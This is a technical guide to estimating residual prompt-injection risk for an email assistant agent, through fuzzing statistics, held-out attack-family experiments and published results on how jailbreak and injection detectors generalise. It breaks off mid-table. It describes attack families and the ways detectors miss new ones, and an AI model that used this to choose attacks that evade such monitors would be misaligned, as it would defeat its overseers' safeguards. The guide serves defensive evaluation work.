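The email team can avoid adaptive bias by dividing the campaign into two phases. In the first, the fuzzer learns as usual. The team then freezes the seed pool and the rule for choosing seeds, makes new runs and calculates the estimate from those runs alone. The fuzzer is somewhat less effective at finding failures in the second phase, but the runs all come from one fixed distribution.

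### Has the fuzzer found everything it can reach?

Testers also use the species formulas to estimate the maximum coverage that a fuzzer could achieve. These estimates are hard to check because nobody knows the true maximum for a large program. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose two checks on 12 such estimators. One uses artificial programs, generated so that the reachable parts are known. The other uses 32 real programs and changes how the runs are grouped, for example by 15-minute or 60-minute intervals. The grouping is arbitrary, so a reliable estimator should give about the same estimate for each grouping.

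The study is a registered report, a plan published before the experiments, so it contains no results yet. The same is true of its successor, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, by Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026). They note that earlier evaluations found the estimates of maximum coverage to be systematically too low, and they plan to test whether feedback is the cause. They will also test a proposed stopping rule based on the idea that feedback hardly matters once the number of elements covered exactly twice reaches the number covered exactly once. The theorem behind the rule assumes that all elements are equally likely to be covered, which is not true of real programs. Until the results appear, an estimate that the fuzzer has found nearly everything is weaker evidence than an estimate that it now rarely finds anything new.

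### What counts as a species for an agent?

For ordinary software, the tester can usually define the species from the code. An agent has no such unit, so the tester has to choose what counts as a species, and that choice can change the estimate from nearly zero to nearly 100%.

| Species | Main difficulty for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Names of the tools, in order | Forwarding to a colleague and to an outsider look the same |
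| Tool names with all their arguments | Emails differ in wording, so nearly every run is new |
| Type of failure | Somebody has to decide where one type ends and the next begins |
| Meaning of the reply | A person or model has to decide which replies mean the same |

VeriGrey, the fuzzer that keeps an input when the agent's tool sequence is new, labels each call with the tool's name and arguments. This suits a search, where an unusual file name may be worth following up. Zhang and colleagues found that the feedback helped most with the hardest attack goals, raising the share achieved from 21.6% to 43.3%, against a rise from 79.1% to 88.1% for the easy ones. New tool sequences are therefore a useful sign of progress towards a failure. But the same labels could be far too fine for an estimate. If 1,900 of the email team's 2,000 runs contained an email with unique wording, Good-Turing would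 put the chance of new behaviour at 95%.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) has this problem with text, because it groups statements by their form and so counts two paraphrases as separate units. The paper therefore treats its novelty estimates as upper bounds. Merging too much hides new behaviour, which is more dangerous for an assurance claim. A reasonable compromise for the email team would be to record the tool names and whether each recipient is inside or outside the company, but not the wording.

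When the assistant behaves randomly, one injection may produce several species. The estimate still works if every run uses a new input, because each run is still an independent draw, but it can be badly wrong if the team repeats inputs. Suppose the team runs 100 injections 20 times each, and each injection always produces the same sequence, which no other injection produces. No sequence occurs only once in the 2,000 runs, so the estimate is zero, even though the next new injection would almost certainly produce a new sequence.

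The team can adapt Lee and Böhme's method to this case by treating all 20 runs on an injection as one sample. It then counts the injections that produced at least one sequence not found with any other injection. In the example, all 100 did, which gives the correct estimate of 100%. This estimate applies to a new injection that the team also runs 20 times.

Agents are also slow and expensive to run. At Bhardwaj's estimated prices for complex agents, the email team's 2,000 runs would cost $10,000 to $30,000. Lee and Böhme's main experiments used programs that had not crashed in the first billion inputs, while VeriGrey's campaigns stopped after at most 100 runs. With 100 runs, one singleton gives an estimate of 1%, and no singletons would give zero, which cannot be right. Lee and Böhme avoid such zeros by counting one singleton when there are none. VeriGrey also turns new sequences into seeds,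 so the standard estimate would have adaptive bias.

### When a new failure looks like old behaviour

The argument linking residual risk to discovery probability fails if a new failure can occur without new behaviour. When each species is defined as a sequence of tool names, the first message forwarded to an outsider would not count as a new species if the assistant had already forwarded something to a colleague. The discovery probability could then be close to zero while the residual risk was still substantial.

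Testers can fix this problem for failures that the judge detects by including its verdict in the definition of a species. Lee and Böhme's definition does this by counting bugs as species alongside code elements. If the judge misses a failure, however, the bound depends entirely on whether the tester's labels distinguish that failure from harmless behaviour. This is a drawback because undetected failures were the main reason to prefer Good-Turing to the zero-failure bound.

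U-Fuzz, a fuzzer for agents with long-term memory, shows how loosely coverage and failures can be related. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, use it to look for cases where an agent has stored a correct fact but uses it incorrectly. For example, a reworded question may no longer retrieve the fact, or an outdated address may rank above the new one. They compared U-Fuzz with a simpler fuzzer that keeps a test only if it reaches a memory entry for the first time. Each made 8,000 runs per campaign on four memory systems, with these averages over three campaigns:

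| Memory system | Entries reached, simple fuzzer | Failures found | Entries reached, U-Fuzz | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 59% | 28 | 62% | 45 |
| A-Mem | 54% | 31 | 55% | 73 |
| Graphiti | 47% | 30 | 46% | 62 |
| MemOS | 65% | 30 | 67% | 54 |

The two fuzzers reached about the same share of memory entries, but U-Fuzz found 1.6 to 2.3 times as many failures. They may have reached different entries, so the table alone does not prove that the additional failures involved entries U-Fuzz had already reached. But Meng and colleagues' other experiments support this explanation. U-Fuzz also looks for new combinations of retrieved entries and for rewordings that change their ranking, and both kinds of feedback helped it find more failures around entries it had already reached. If a tester had defined species as memory entries, the discovery probability would not have accounted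 for such failures.

### What complete mutation coverage guarantees

U-Fuzz can guarantee a different kind of completeness. At the start of each round, it lists every valid combination of a seed, a mutation operator (one way of changing the test) and a target, such as a name in the question or a fact in memory. Mutation coverage is the share of these combinations for which the fuzzer has run at least one valid test:

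$$\text{mutation coverage} = \frac{\text{combinations tested}}{\text{combinations listed}}.$$

The fuzzer tries the untested combinations before generating extra variants. If each combination yields a valid test within a fixed number of attempts and the budget covers them all, coverage for that round reaches 100%. Meng and colleagues state that this guarantee applies only to the operators and targets on the list.

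The email team could do the same with its stored messages. With 50 messages and one form of each of the eight mutation families, the list would have 400 entries. Full coverage would show that the team had tried every entry, such as the translation of message 17. It would not put an upper bound on the failure rate, because each entry needs only a single run. It would also leave out the many other possible translations of message 17.

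In Meng and colleagues' experiments, removing any one of U-Fuzz's six operators reduced the number of failures found. An operator that nobody has thought of would probably reveal failures too, but testers cannot include it in a list of what is left to test.

### The estimate describes the same fuzzer, continuing

When U-Fuzz used only the operators that change the question, it found failures quickly at first and then slowed down as it ran out of useful variations. It found about 40 failures this way in the 8,000-run campaigns on Graphiti, and 62 in the same number of runs when it could also change the contents of the memory. The slowdown in the first campaign indicated that few failures remained for the question operators to find, but a tester who saw only that campaign might have concluded that few remained at all.

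Böhme's hypothesis and the formulas cover only the species "within the fuzzer's search space". Let $p_i$ be the probability that the email team's fuzzer triggers behaviour $i$ on the next run, and $q_i$ the probability that an attacker's next message does. Good-Turing estimates the sum of $p_i$ over all behaviours not yet seen. The attacker's chance of causing new behaviour is the sum of $q_i$ over the same behaviours. The first sum can be 0.6% while the second is 90%, because the fuzzer may almost never produce the kind of message the attacker sends. Another 100,000 runs would make the first sum smaller and its estimate more precise, but would provide no information about the $q_i$.

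If the team knows where future inputs will come from, it can sample from that source instead. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the total probability of unseen failures when the tests reflect how people will use the system. The bound remains valid even if testers check it repeatedly and stop whenever they like. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea from unseen situations to those with too little data, which would suit the email assistant because it needs more than one run in each situation. The team could apply both methods to ordinary office mail by sampling from the messages that customers and colleagues send.

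Attackers do not provide such a sample. When the threat is an attacker, a low discovery probability mainly gives the email team a good reason to stop running its current fuzzer and spend the remaining budget on one with different mutation families.

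## How is a held-out family experiment designed?

Because the email team cannot test the assistant on a mutation family that nobody has invented yet, it imitates the situation by leaving one of its eight families out of all development. The team improves the assistant with the other seven, then measures how often the assistant fails on the excluded family. Repeating this for each family produces eight failure rates for attacks that the developers had not prepared for. Keeping every trace of the excluded family away from the developers is difficult. Even if that succeeds, eight families are a small sample of those that attackers might invent.

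### Why a random split leaks

Machine learning researchers often hold data out by assigning, say, 80% of the examples to development at random and keeping the rest for the test. This goes wrong with a fuzzer's output, because many of the examples come from the same seed input. Moshood and colleagues, for example, applied seven mutation operators to 97 seed prompts and tested 1,836 mutants, about 19 per seed prompt. (They changed nothing in the models they tested, so they did not need a split.)

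If the email team writes five variants of each of 50 seed inputs in each of the eight families, it has 2,000 messages. After a random split, almost every test message has siblings from the same seed input in the development set. The four siblings that also share its family all land in the test set only about once in 600 cases. A filter that has learned the wording of message 17 would therefore catch most of that message's siblings in the test, and the team would mistake this for protection against new attacks.

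The size of the error varies. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) measured it for models that sort purchases into categories by their descriptions. For models that learn from the words, a split that left identical descriptions in both the training and test sets overstated accuracy by 0.8 to 8.6 percentage points across all 24 comparisons. According to *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), the effect of memorised duplicates depends on the model's capacity and the number of duplicates. Both are high when developers train a large language model on a fuzzer's mutants, so the email team's error could well be larger.

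To prevent such leaks, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends splitting the data by a natural unit, such as the prompt, and never row by row. It assigns each unit using a hash, a fixed calculation that turns the unit's name into a number. Shuffling a list instead would reassign units without warning whenever the dataset grew, and a fuzzer keeps adding data.

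Splitting by seed input still leaves every family on both sides. To imitate a new kind of attack, the team has to split by family as well, which divides the 400 combinations of seed input and family into four groups:

| | 40 seed inputs used in development | 10 new seed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Seven development families | 280 combinations for development | 70 to test new requests in known families |
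| Held-out family | 40 to test known requests in a new family | 10 to test new requests in a new family |

The 10 combinations in the last group come closest to a new attack. Ten seed inputs is a small sample, so the team should collect more for the test.

A related problem arises when all the prompts in a family make the same request, because a detector can do well by recognising that request. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) evaluated detectors on twelve families of jailbreaks. In one family, the published prompts shared an underlying request and differed mainly in a string of characters at the end. Tehabsim and colleagues rebuilt this family with 850 different requests. They also tested the requests without the added strings, which shows how much of the detection is due to the request alone.

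### The procedure

The experiment has seven steps:

1. Define the families by mechanism, and write the definitions down before measuring anything.
2. Remove near-duplicates.
3. Divide the seed inputs into a development group and a test group.
4. Improve the assistant using seven families and the development seed inputs.
5. Freeze the assistant, including its instructions, filters, thresholds and sampling settings.
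6. Run it repeatedly on the excluded family with the test seed inputs, using a new random seed for each run.
7. Return to the original assistant, exclude the next family, and continue until every family has had its turn.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, uses the same rotation for detectors of malicious prompts, but leaves out a whole dataset each time. If $S_{-j}$ is the system developed without family $j$, and $p_j(S)$ is the failure rate of system $S$ on that family, the result of round $j$ is

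$$h_j = p_j(S_{-j}).$$

Published taxonomies can help a team define its families. *AttackEval* (2026) divides prompt injections into ten categories within three classes: syntactic, contextual, and semantic or social. It also found that attacks combining several categories were much more effective than those using only one. A translated appeal to authority belongs to both the translation and authority families, so the team has to remove it from the development data when holding out either family.

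To find near-duplicates, the team can set a similarity threshold and keep messages that exceed it on the same side of the split. *Refnd* (2026) does this for peptides (short chains of amino acids) that are more than 50% identical. A random split had left many test peptides with an almost identical neighbour in the training data. However, a similarity measure may miss a translated copy of a message, so the fuzzer should also record which seed input each message came from.

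The team should also check that the messages still make the same request as the seed input. In Moshood and colleagues' study, automatic judges flagged 312 mutants as having turned a refusal into compliance, but people confirmed only 19 as cases where the mutant kept the harmful intent and the model really complied. If half of the email team's translations were garbled, a low failure rate might only reflect bad translations.

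Tuning includes every choice made after seeing results. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) excluded the held-out family from training and from validation, where developers choose settings. Fomin was less strict with some models, using average accuracy on the held-out datasets to choose which layer the detector reads. The results for those models are therefore probably a little too good.

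Software can be reset between rounds, but an engineer who has repaired the assistant against translated injections in one round will remember them in the next. The team can avoid this by automating the repairs, for example by further training on recorded failures, or by giving each round to different people. The team must also pay for eight rounds of development. Fomin's classifiers took minutes to train, but he notes that the rotation could be prohibitively expensive with larger training runs.

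Freezing the thresholds matters because a filter can stop more attacks simply by blocking more of everything. Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. It then flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the model. The email team should therefore set its thresholds on ordinary office mail before the test and report the share of ordinary mail the assistant blocks.

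Development can also turn out differently by chance. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* measures this by comparing two sound procedures that differ only in their random seed. For random forests, a common type of model, a different seed had a 10.4% chance of reversing which algorithm looked better. The email team could similarly repeat one round of development, changing only the random seed, and treat any effect smaller than the difference between the two results as noise.

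The rotation evaluates a way of developing the assistant, and none of the eight versions is the one the company will release. The company will presumably use all eight families to develop the final version, which leaves none to test it on. The team can infer that this version is probably at least as good as the other eight, but to measure it, they have to keep a family out of its development permanently.

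### Held out of hardening or held out of discovery

The team hardens the assistant, making it more resistant to attacks, while holding out each mutation family in turn. The experiment then shows whether a fix also works against attacks that its developers did not have.

A family can also be held out of discovery. The team leaves the assistant unchanged, measures its failure rate on seven families, predicts the rate on the eighth, and checks the prediction. This tests whether a company can estimate the risk from unfamiliar attacks using the results of familiar ones. It also takes much less work, because the same eight measurements provide all eight comparisons.

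Suppose nobody has tuned a version of the assistant on any of the eight families, and it fails on them in 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 21% of runs. If the team predicts each rate from the average of the other seven, its prediction for the worst family is 3.9%, less than a fifth of the true rate. For the best family it predicts 6.7%, nearly seven times the true rate. The average of the other families is a poor predictor here, even if the team has measured their rates precisely.

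A system can do well in one kind of experiment and badly in the other. A fix that halves the failure rate on every family carries over perfectly, but the rates remain as uneven and as hard to predict as before. An assistant might instead fail in about 10% of runs on every family, so its failure rate is easy to predict, while a filter that memorises wordings does not reduce failures on a held-out family.

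### The generalisation gap

The simplest summary of a round is the generalisation gap, the failure rate on the held-out family minus the average failure rate on the families used in development:

$$G_j = p_j(S_{-j}) - \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i \neq j} p_i(S_{-j}).$$

The team should use new seed inputs for both terms, or the gap will also include the advantage of having seen the requests before.

A large gap does not necessarily mean that a fix carried over badly, because the held-out family may have been harder from the start. For example, suppose that before any fix the assistant fails on 40% of translated injections and 4% of those laid out as tables or forms. After each round, its average failure rate on the seven development families is 2%:

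| Held-out family | Before the fix | Fix developed without the family | Fix developed with the family | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 40% | 28% | 4% | 26 points |
| Formatting | 4% | 4% | 1% | 2 points |

The fix prevented almost a third of the failures on translated injections and none of those on formatted ones. The gap alone is misleading, because it makes the fix appear to generalise badly to translation and well to formatting.

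Researchers in image recognition have faced a similar difficulty. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new set of test photographs, collected to resemble a well-known older set as closely as possible. Existing models were much less accurate on the new photographs. The paper gives three possible causes for the drop. Developers may have adapted their models to the old photographs over the years, the new ones may come from a different and perhaps harder distribution, and chance may have affected which photographs were included. Chance could hardly explain a large drop, because with 10,000 photographs the interval for the accuracy is at most about one percentage point either way. (Confusingly, the paper uses "generalization gap" for this chance component only.) The email team's gap likewise combines adaptation to the development families with differences in difficulty.

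### A transfer ratio

To separate the two, the team can compare a fix developed without the family with one developed with it. The following transfer ratio is a construction for this example and not an established measure:

$$T_j = \frac{p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{without}}}{p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{with}}}.$$

All three failure rates are for family $j$. For translation, the fix developed without the family reduced the rate from 40% to 28%, a drop of 12 points. The fix developed with it reduced the rate from 40% to 4%, a drop of 36 points. The transfer ratio is therefore 12/36, or one third. A ratio of 1 would mean that seeing translated injections did not help the developers reduce the rate any further, and a ratio of 0 would mean that the fix developed without them did not reduce the rate at all.

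A fix can make the held-out family more dangerous, in which case the ratio is negative. Tehabsim and colleagues changed the example prompts that a detector uses for comparison, so that they better represented one family of jailbreaks. This sometimes reduced the detector's coverage of other families.

The measurement requires one more version of the assistant, developed with all eight families, which provides $p_{\text{with}}$ for every round. The ratio is less precise than the rates it comes from. With 200 independent runs for each of the three rates, an approximate 95% interval for the translation ratio is 0.12 to 0.55. For formatting, even the best fix gains only three points, which is about the margin of error of that difference, so the ratio is practically meaningless. The team should always report the three rates along with the ratio.

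Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, used a similar ratio for image classifiers. They divided a model's accuracy under an attack by the best accuracy a standard model achieves after training against the same attack, then multiplied by 100. This makes easy and difficult attacks comparable, but an undefended model does not start from zero, and one averaged 14 across six attacks. The transfer ratio therefore subtracts the starting rate.

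Their results also show why a team should measure the held-out families again whenever it strengthens a fix. Training against larger and larger changes to individual pixels raised one model's score on that kind of attack from 72 to 88, while its average score on the six other attacks fell from 42 to 32. Kang and colleagues advise against training on those six attacks, because the score would no longer measure robustness to unforeseen attacks.

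### Eight families are a sample of eight

The email team could run each held-out family 10,000 times and know all eight failure rates almost exactly, but it would still have only eight families from which to estimate the failure rate for new ones. More runs within a family add little to that estimate, for the same reason that repeating one input adds little to the estimate for injections in general.

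Suppose the team counts a family as failing if the assistant's failure rate on it is above 1%, and none of the eight fails. If the families are a random sample of all those that attackers might use, the zero-failure bound with $n = 8$ is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/8} \approx 31\%.$$

The 95% upper bound on the share of families that fail would then be 31%. Bringing the bound below 10% takes 29 families with no failures, and bringing it below 5% takes 59. Nayan and colleagues rotated through four families of attacks, for which even a perfect result would give a bound of 53%.

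Averages have the same limitation. The eight rates range from 1% to 21%, with a mean of 6%. A conventional 95% interval for the mean over all families runs from about 0.5% to 11.5%, and even this interval is rough because there are only eight rates and they vary so much.

### What might a ninth family do?

An attacker will use a particular family, and its failure rate may be far from the mean. We can infer something about a ninth family from the other eight if it is exchangeable with them, meaning that the order of the nine families doesn't affect the probability of any set of results. The families need not be independent, but there must be nothing special about the last one.

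If the nine families are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the highest failure rate. The probability that the ninth exceeds 21%, the highest rate among the other eight, is therefore at most 1/9, or about 11%. (Ties can make it lower.) This holds for any distribution of failure rates, and also for measured rates if the team tests every family in the same way and with the same number of runs. But it does not limit how far above 21% the ninth family's rate may be. The team would need 19 known families to reduce the probability that a new one exceeds the worst of them to 5%.

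The 1/9 figure applies to a single frozen version of the assistant tested on all nine families. In the rotation, each rate comes from a slightly different version, so 1/9 is only approximate.

Real attackers violate exchangeability because they choose what to send by what works. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with an automated adaptive attacker over hundreds of rounds. In more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. An attacker like this doesn't draw the ninth family at random. If someone tries $m$ new families and uses the best one, the probability that it exceeds the worst of the eight known families is

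$$\frac{m}{m+8},$$

even if all of the families are exchangeable before the attacker chooses. With eight new families to choose from, the probability is 50%. An attacker who knows which families the team tested, and avoids anything similar, may do better still.

### A model of the differences between families

Ranking the families uses little of the information in the data. A hierarchical model uses more by treating the failure rates themselves as draws from a distribution. If $X_j$ is the number of failures in $n_j$ runs on family $j$, a common version is

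$$X_j \sim \text{Binomial}(n_j, p_j), \qquad \ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} \sim \text{Normal}(\mu, \tau^2).$$

The binomial part describes the chance variation between runs. The normal part describes how families differ, with $\mu$ for the typical family and $\tau$ for the spread. Families can have different numbers of runs, and the statistical model pulls the estimate for a family with few runs towards the average of the others. It also predicts the failure rate of a new family.

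If each family has enough runs that the variation within it can be ignored, the eight rates give a typical failure rate of about 4% for a new family. Under the model, a ninth family has about a 7% chance of a failure rate above 21% and about a 5% chance of one above 25%. These predictions are more precise than those from the ranking argument because the model assumes that the transformed rates follow a bell curve. Eight families are too few to check that assumption, especially in the upper tail, where the dangerous families are. The model also assumes exchangeability, so its predictions do not apply to an attacker who searches for the most effective family.

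### Where does one family end and the next begin?

All these figures depend on how the team draws the boundaries between families. If it divided dilution into four families according to the kind of innocent text, it would have 11 families instead of eight. If no family failed, the upper bound would then fall from 31% to 24%, though the team had learned nothing new. If it divided the family with the 21% failure rate into three families with that same rate, the mean would rise from 6% to 9%.

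When held-out families are narrow, related attacks can also remain in the development data. Fomin tested this by comparing two ways of holding data out. When he held out one dataset at a time, the detector classified 71.1% of directly harmful requests correctly. When he held out both collections of these requests together, it classified only 44.6% correctly. The two collections were evidently similar enough for a detector trained on one to recognise much of the other. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. On one collection of email injections, accuracy was 9.9 points higher when the related collections were left out of the training data.

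The email team should therefore repeat its analysis with broader groups, for example by holding out authority and pressure together as social attacks. If the results change a lot, it should rely on the broader grouping, since a new attack may not closely resemble any of the families in development. Broader groups also leave a smaller sample, so finding no failures across AttackEval's three classes would still give a bound of 63%.

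Careful boundaries cannot make the collection representative. Fomin warns that holding out datasets can make a detector look better or worse than it is if the datasets are unlike real traffic. He also stresses that the method measures the effect of a fixed change in the data, and that a detector with a small gap may still be vulnerable to an attack designed to evade it.

### Repeated use spoils a held-out family

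After the first test on translated injections, somebody will want to investigate the assistant's failures and test again. Once the results influence the next version, translation is no longer fully held out, even if nobody reads the messages. A team that tries 30 filter settings and keeps the one with the lowest failure rate on translated injections has tuned the filter on the held-out family.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the effect in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using artificial data that contained no pattern, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. Their simulated analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the correct answer in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier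 appeared to be over 63% accurate on the held-out examples because the analyst had already used those examples to choose the attributes.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program through which the analyst queries the held-out data. For each query, it compares the results on the development data and the held-out data. If the two agree within a slightly randomised margin, it returns the development result, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the experiment with no pattern, the accuracy it reported stayed within a few percentage points of the true 50%. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a similar scheme for a wider range of hypotheses.

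Eight families are too few for Thresholdout, because its guarantee requires many independent held-out items and here each family is one item. To keep the error within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 670,000 items for a single question. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the constants in the proof for direct use, and 10,000 items were enough in their experiment, but that is still far more than eight. The team could apply the method to thousands of messages within one family, but the guarantee would then cover new messages from that family, not new families.

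Another result in the same paper is more useful for a small team. If all earlier answers about the held-out data fit into $k$ bits, they multiply the probability of an error by at most $2^k$. Suppose the team learns only "pass" or "fail" each time it tests a new version on the same stored messages. After three tests, an error probability of 5% could have grown to 40%. To keep it at 5%, the team has to run the fourth test at an error probability of 0.625%. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% then takes 505 clean runs, the same number as for each of eight simultaneous bounds. A full report of which messages failed would contain far more than three bits.

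New messages from the same family prevent developers from adapting to the stored messages, but they still know the family's mechanism. Testers should therefore record every look at a held-out family and what the developers learned from it. Once a family has influenced a decision, testers should move it to the development set and find a new one for the next test. New families are scarce, so it makes sense to keep at least one sealed until the release candidate is frozen, then use it for a single test.

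## What have held-out experiments found?

Detectors of malicious prompts usually do much worse on data that their developers did not use. In one large comparison, detectors that looked almost perfect in ordinary tests made roughly twenty or more times as many ranking errors when tested on a dataset left entirely out of their training. In one experiment, though, a detector caught nearly every attack from families left out of its training. Almost all of this evidence is about detectors, which a company would place in front of an agent, rather than about agents themselves.

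The studies also differ in what they hold out. A new dataset changes the attacks, the harmless examples, the formatting and often the definition of an attack at once. A new family changes only the mechanism, if the tester keeps the underlying requests the same. A new task changes what the user wants and what kind of text the model reads, and a new model changes the system itself. A detector may work under one of these changes and fail under another.

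### From images to jailbreaks

Kang and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind on image classifiers and found that training against one kind of attack could lower robustness to others. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2023) extended this work with eighteen new attacks and found several training methods that made models more robust to attacks not used in training.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, asked a similar question about jailbreaks. They gave each defence a few examples of every jailbreak strategy, generated many similar prompts from them, and let the defence adapt. With a single example per strategy, the best defence cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on further prompts of the same kind and more than 15 on a separate set of variants. Variants of a known strategy are an easier test than a new strategy, and later studies have held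 out more.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Fomin combined 18 public datasets into a collection of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections in emails and tool outputs, ordinary questions and office mail. The detectors are simple classifiers that use the internal activations of an open language model as it processes a prompt.

The main measure is the AUC, short for area under the curve. If a tester picks one malicious and one harmless prompt at random, the AUC is the probability that the detector gives the malicious one the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Ordinary cross-validation splits all the prompts at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so every dataset appears on both sides. Fomin compared this with leaving out one dataset at a time:

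| Model whose activations the detector reads | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The paper reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, where a point is 0.01 (the rounded values for the smallest model differ by slightly more). With Llama, the detector ranked about 1 in 250 pairs wrongly under cross-validation and 1 in 11 when the dataset was new. Some of the gap may come from the calculation. Eleven of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so Fomin had to pool the scores from all rounds, although each round's detector has its own scale.

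Accuracy on individual datasets does not have this problem. For the six datasets with official test sets, accuracy with Llama fell by 1 to 25 percentage points when the dataset was left out of training. Most relevant to the email team, the detector wrongly flagged about 17% of ordinary office emails when that collection was left out of training, compared with under 1% when it was included. It also caught only 71% of the injections from the LLMail-Inject contest when none of them were in the training data.

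A good result for one model may not hold for another. When InjecAgent was held out, the detector based on Llama caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's injections, while the one based on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

### Do shortcuts explain the gap?

If every prompt in a dataset is malicious, a detector can learn to recognise the dataset, perhaps from its formatting alone, instead of the attack. Fomin showed that this would be easy, because a classifier trained on the same activations correctly identified the dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time.

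To look for such shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. If $w_j$ is the weight that the detector gives to feature $j$, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without dataset $i$, the retention of the feature is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A retention near 1 means that the feature matters about as much whichever dataset is missing, while a low or negative retention means that its usefulness depends on one dataset. Retention was at most 0.5 for 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features with Llama and for 22 of the 50 with Gemma. The 0.5 cut-off is arbitrary, and other choices would have put the share for Llama between 14% and 56%.

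The shortcuts exist, but nobody has shown that they cause the gap. When Fomin removed the 14 features, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Single-label datasets can't fully explain the gap either, since it was 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both attacks and harmless prompts.

Seven standard remedies also failed, changing average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst removed the parts of the activations that best identify the dataset. This raised accuracy on the contest emails by 21 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34, so some of the information that identifies a dataset also seems to help identify attacks.

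A simpler cause, the lack of similar attacks in the training data, probably contributes too. One of the datasets consists of attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password. The detector's accuracy on these prompts fell from 99.5% to 79.4% when it had never seen such prompts labelled as attacks.

### New sources and altered spelling

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested new sources and a new mutation family separately. They used nine collections of jailbreaks and harmful requests. In one test they trained on four collections and tested on the other five. In another they mixed all nine, then altered the spelling and characters of the test prompts, much as the email team's re-encoding family does. These are the shares of attacks that three detectors caught:

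| Detector | Random split | Five new sources | Altered spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees using word frequencies) | 95.9% | 26.0% | 94.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned | 97.1% | 66.5% | 55.7% |
| Mamba-130M, fine-tuned | 95.6% | 97.5% | 94.2% |

All three detectors look equally good on the random split. LightGBM handles altered spelling but misses most attacks from new sources, while Gemma does much better than LightGBM on new sources but much worse on altered spelling. A team that tested only one of these changes would therefore have chosen the wrong detector for the other.

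Mamba's results are a less convincing exception than the table suggests. The test with new sources has 3,196 attacks and only 100 harmless prompts, and the reported precision implies that Mamba flagged about 41 of those 100. Mamba also trained on prompts with altered spelling. The paper describes one version of Mamba for all the tests, so its training data may have included the supposedly new sources too.

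F1, the usual summary score, is misleading here because there are so few harmless prompts. It combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a detector that labels every prompt an attack would score 0.985. Gemma scored 0.795 with the five sources left out and 0.997 after training on the random mixture. This comparison exaggerates the effect of new sources, because a random split would have put about 70% of the test prompts into the training data.

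### A good ranking with a bad threshold

The AUC does not determine where to set the threshold above which the detector blocks a prompt, so Tehabsim and colleagues measured the share of each jailbreak family that detectors catch at a fixed false-alarm rate. The models are several generations old, but the statistical problem is not specific to them.

One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 known prompts. The malicious half of these are plain harmful requests, so the jailbreak families are all held out. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUC of 0.942 for a family that adds a string of characters to the request. But with a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts from real users, it caught only 11% of that family. A slightly lower threshold would have caught all of it and raised false alarms from 5.4% to 7.6%. Eleven of 16 combinations of detector and model had at least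 one sizeable family with an AUC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20%. With false alarms limited to 1%, no detector that uses activations or other internal signals caught more than 42% of attacks on average across the twelve families.

Tehabsim and colleagues also replaced 200 of MTK's known malicious prompts with prompts built like those in this family. On Llama-3, this raised detection of the family from 0.2% to 100%, whereas replacing the same 200 with ordinary harmful requests left it at 0.2%, so nearly all of the protection there came from having seen the family. Average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the added family from 44% to 32%, and of the others from 47% to under 10%.

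Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three released detectors of prompt injection and a language model used as a detector. For each one, Biswas set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts in a collection of direct injections, then kept that threshold for other kinds of attack. The detectors missed the following shares:

| Detector | Direct injections | Harmful content in documents | Changed task in documents | Jailbreaks |
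|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 55% | 65% | 69% | 14% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, large | 53% | 22% | 69% | 1% |
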